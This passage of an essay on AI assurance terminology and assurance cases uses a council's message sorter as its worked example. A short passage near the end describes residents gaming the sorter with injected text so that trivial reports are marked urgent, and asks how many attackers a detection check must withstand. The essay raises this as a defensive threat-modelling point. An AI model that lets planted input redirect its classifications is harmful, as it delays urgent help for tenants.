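Levene and colleagues warn that similar terms can differ significantly in meaning, and they suggest using the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989. This is reasonable for most of the vocabulary, but the standard defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. The standard also conflicts with the R3 grouping, because it treats reliability as part of robustness, while R3 places the two side by side.

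### The British terminology tool

In November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The tool would define key terms used in the UK and elsewhere and explain how they relate to each other. DSIT had already started work on it with NIST and NPL, and hoped it would become a global point of reference. DSIT did not expect everyone to adopt the same terms soon, so it wanted a way to translate between the different ones in use.

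The department commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers, along with 30 interviews. Houghton and King (2024) reported in *AI Assurance Taxonomies* that only 10% of those surveyed preferred the government's term, "AI assurance", for the work of making sure that AI does what it should. Another 30% preferred "AI governance", and 20% preferred "AI quality assurance". Half thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. When asked what made the terminology hard to understand, 31% mentioned the lack of international standardisation.

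Interviewees broadly supported a translation tool, but survey respondents had no clear preference about its form: 26% chose an interactive tool based on regulatory principles, 21% a plain glossary, and 21% a tool that followed the stages of AI development. Some leaders worried that firms would think any assurance techniques the tool mentioned were compulsory.

The tool's current status is unclear. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists the government's next steps as a consortium to develop an assurance profession, a skills framework, a study of the information assurers need, and an £11 million innovation fund. The terminology tool is not among them. techUK's *One year on*, a trade association's notice for an event in September 2026, lists the same four steps. There was no sign of a published tool by December 2026, though DSIT may still be working on it.

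### Changing the words

Chinese engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as 安全 (*anquan*), a problem that a glossary can't easily fix. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security, or 安保性 (*anbaoxing*) for security as a property of a system. Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* for the protection of people and institutions abroad.

His examples include three Chinese standards for vehicles, whose titles use "information security" in Chinese but "cybersecurity" in English. He also points out that Chinese has settled terms for these two branches of security but no separate word for security as a whole, so protecting a supply chain or a model's weights has no obvious place in the vocabulary. He rejected other candidates as too narrow. *Anfang* (安防) makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and another word covers only confidentiality.

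Zhao thinks the strongest objection is that the existing terms are entrenched in laws, standards, textbooks and the names of academic subjects. He would leave all official names alone and ask people writing new papers, courses and project documents to put his term beside the official one. He also argues that entrenchment makes the change more urgent, because context shows which kind of *anquan* somebody means in conversation but is less help when the word is a field in a database or a line in a review checklist.

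Another objection is that *anbao* suggests guarding buildings rather than computing. Zhao replies that "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside computing, and that the word's public associations are a useful reminder that security protects people and institutions as well as data. Critics also say that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. He answers that doctors need separate words for causes, symptoms and treatments even though these are intertwined too.

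The last reply is convincing, because nobody can describe how a security problem causes a safety problem without naming both. Zhao doesn't discuss a drawback of the plan for a gradual change, which is that for some years an engineer who searched for one term would miss papers that used only the other. Zhao accepts that the proposal may fail, and expects people to keep using the word only if it saves them trouble.

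Zhao opens with a British example. The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, stressing national security and criminal misuse. For Zhao, this shows that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English. The usual Chinese translation would make the two names identical, so the announcement of the change would make little sense.

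But the new name only indicates which risks the institute will concentrate on, not how well a model must resist misuse to count as secure. Having separate words for safety and security also allows people to distinguish the two concepts but doesn't ensure that they do. English speakers still confuse them, as the different uses of "safety" in AI show.

### From definitions to claims

Readers of an assurance case don't need a general definition of "reliable" or "robust" if they know exactly what someone claims about a system. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but they count it as assurance only if it justifies a bound on failures. They explain this in terms of risk, which is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If the severity is fixed, limiting the frequency also limits the risk.

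The claim also has to specify which failures count. Bloomfield and Rushby use a model in which a system is working, in error, in a safe failure or in an unsafe failure. A stopped train is a safe failure and a crashed train is an unsafe one. If the council's sorter can't read a message and leaves it for staff, the failure is safe as long as somebody reads the message soon. If the sorter files a report of a gas leak as routine and nobody notices, the failure is unsafe. A bound of one failure in 1,000 messages matters much more if it applies to missed gas leaks than if it applies to messages left for staff.

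Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) included assurance cases in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, their proposal to the Council of Europe for people who design, develop or use AI systems. To build an assurance case, a team begins with a goal, such as safety, and decides which properties the system needs to achieve it. The team then works to give the system those properties and collects evidence of what it did. It returns to these steps as the project changes. Leslie and colleagues thought a single online platform would be the best way to deliver their framework. The Alan Turing Institute has since built the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source web tool for assurance cases on which a team can lay out its goal, claims and evidence as a diagram.

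Readers of such a case need to check whether the evidence concerns the project or the system. For example, minutes of a workshop on typos are good evidence that the team thought about typos but no evidence that the sorter can handle them.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method puts more emphasis on doubt. As Zhao describes it, a case also sets out the theories it relies on and its possible defeaters, or reasons it might be wrong, so that developers, regulators and the public can challenge any part. This also tests the case's vocabulary, because a reviewer can raise a defeater only against a claim that could be false. For example, "The system is robust" is hard to challenge because it is unclear what would refute it.

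### A case for the council's sorter

Suppose a supplier tells the council that its sorter is robust. The council starts by writing down what it needs from the whole service, including the operating envelope:

*For messages in English, sent by form or email in ordinary weeks with a duty officer at work, at least 90% of tenants who report an emergency get an answer within an hour.*

It then divides this main claim into three smaller ones:

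- Performance: the sorter finds at least 95% of urgent messages when the spelling is tidy.
- Robustness: recall falls by no more than two percentage points when a tester makes up to three random swaps of neighbouring letters in each message.
- Capacity: the duty officer answers every message labelled urgent within an hour.

If all three hold, at least 93% of tenants with an emergency will get an answer in time, even if they all make typos of this kind. The second claim replaces the supplier's word "robust" with a measure (recall), a change (letter swaps) and a tolerance (two points). The envelope comes from the main claim.

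To test it, the council takes 1,000 tidy urgent messages from its archive and runs each through the sorter twice, once as written and once with random swaps. Levene and colleagues call this metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. The sorter finds 960 of the original messages and 948 of the altered ones. Recall falls by 1.2 points, which appears to be within the tolerance.

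But Levene and colleagues insist that a measurement without a stated uncertainty is incomplete. Suppose the sorter found 20 messages only in their original form and eight only in their altered form. If the messages are independent, the 95% range for the drop is about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the true figure could be above the limit. When the council repeats the test with 4,000 messages and gets the same proportions, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7 points, which supports the claim. The larger test also supports the performance claim, because the range for recall on the original messages is now 95.4% to 96.6%.

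Reviewers then look for defeaters:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96% recall on 4,000 tidy messages | The supplier trained the sorter on the same archive | Test it on messages that arrived after training |
| Robustness | A drop of 1.2 points with swapped letters | Phones also replace whole words by autocorrect | Add autocorrect errors to the claim and the test |
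| Capacity | Three months of the duty officer's logs | Residents learn how to get potholes marked urgent | See below |

The last defeater comes from security. Suppose the man with the pothole posts his trick on a neighbourhood forum, and 30 residents use it on the same evening. If the duty officer can handle six messages an hour, the false emergencies create a queue of up to five hours. A tenant who reports a gas leak at the end of that evening waits until the officer has cleared the queue.

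The first two claims are still true, because the sorter finds as many urgent messages as before and typos do no more damage. But the capacity claim is false, and the main claim may therefore be false too. Anyone who had asked only whether the sorter was robust would have found nothing wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that failures often result from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. Here the weak point is the officer's time, which no test of the model would measure.

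The council could add a check that catches nine out of ten injected messages. Three of the 30 would get through and take up half an hour of the officer's time. If 100 residents tried the trick, ten would get through and the queue would be an hour and 40 minutes long, before counting any real emergencies. The capacity claim therefore needs a threat model that includes the number of attackers. It might cover up to 30 residents in one evening, who can type anything into the form but can't see the council's instructions to the model. The evidence would have to include attempts by testers who know about the check and try to get around it, since residents will do the same.

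This version of the case is longer than "the system is robust" and makes a more limited claim. It is useful in a contract because the buyer can tell if the supplier fails to meet it.

### Linking safety and security work

If the housing manager wrote the whole case, they could easily miss the security defeater. Safety and security specialists look for different problems. Zhao describes a framework by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly for coordinating their work, known as safety-security co-assurance. Johnson and Kelly found that the two professions differ in processes, information, language and philosophy. They recommend that the two groups work fairly independently and give each other the information they need at agreed points.

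The council has a good reason to do this. A rule that sends every message containing the word "gas" to the duty officer is a sensible safety measure, but a resident who learns of it can jump the queue by mentioning gas. Zhao gives similar examples from engineering, such as remote diagnostic connections and emergency maintenance passwords, which exist for safety but also give attackers a way in. Under co-assurance, the housing manager would tell the IT officer about the rule before introducing it, and the IT officer would test how easily people could abuse it.

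The IT officer also needs information from the housing manager. If the officer wanted every resident to log in before sending a message, the manager could point out that an elderly tenant without heating may not have an account. If the two jobs were combined, a single checklist for "safe and secure" could easily omit one of these questions.

Zhao cites a review which found that research has concentrated on how security affects safety and still lacks explicit models of how each affects the other. The council can therefore use co-assurance to work out who should talk to whom and when, but it is less useful for calculating whether the gas rule prevents more harm than it causes.

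### Agreed words and disputed thresholds

People can agree on a word's definition and still disagree about how much of the property they want. One of Houghton and King's interviewees, a developer in the self-driving car industry, asked "how much evidence is enough evidence?" A glossary does not settle this. The supplier and the housing manager could both accept NPL's definition of robustness, which requires high performance in a wide range of conditions, without noticing that they disagree about whether 90% recall is high.

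A shared definition may delay the argument until something goes wrong, because both sides think they have already agreed. DSIT raises a related concern that certifying the processes assurance firms use could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, because best practice is still emerging.

An assurance case makes the disagreement explicit. The council receives about 7,300 urgent messages a year. If all of them contained typos, a tolerance of two points would allow up to 146 extra missed emergencies a year, and a tolerance of five points would allow up to 365, or one a day. The supplier might offer five points and the housing manager might want one. They would still have to negotiate, but each would know what the other's figure meant for tenants.

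The case can't show which figure is right. Someone answerable to the tenants should decide that, but a supplier who writes the case alone can avoid the decision by choosing claims that are easy to prove. For example, the supplier could test one swapped letter instead of three, and every statement in the case would still be true.

There are still good reasons to keep thresholds out of glossaries. No single limit would suit every system, as the AI Act's drafters also found. Including pass marks would also have given some basis to business leaders' fears that a terminology tool would create new obligations. A glossary can help the council find out which property a supplier means, but the council then needs a claim with numbers before it signs anything.

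The evidence on how far any of these methods reduces misunderstanding is mostly indirect. Houghton and King measured the demand for a translation tool but not its effect. American agencies' use of the NIST glossary shows that people find it convenient. Zhao supports his proposal with arguments and examples rather than a trial.

A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group of officials a glossary and another a short assurance case, show both groups the same test results for the sorter, and ask whether they would accept it. If the officials with the glossary all used "robust" the same way but disagreed about whether to accept the sorter, the objection about thresholds would be correct. If the officials with the assurance case disagreed just as much, writing down the numbers would have helped less than its supporters expect.
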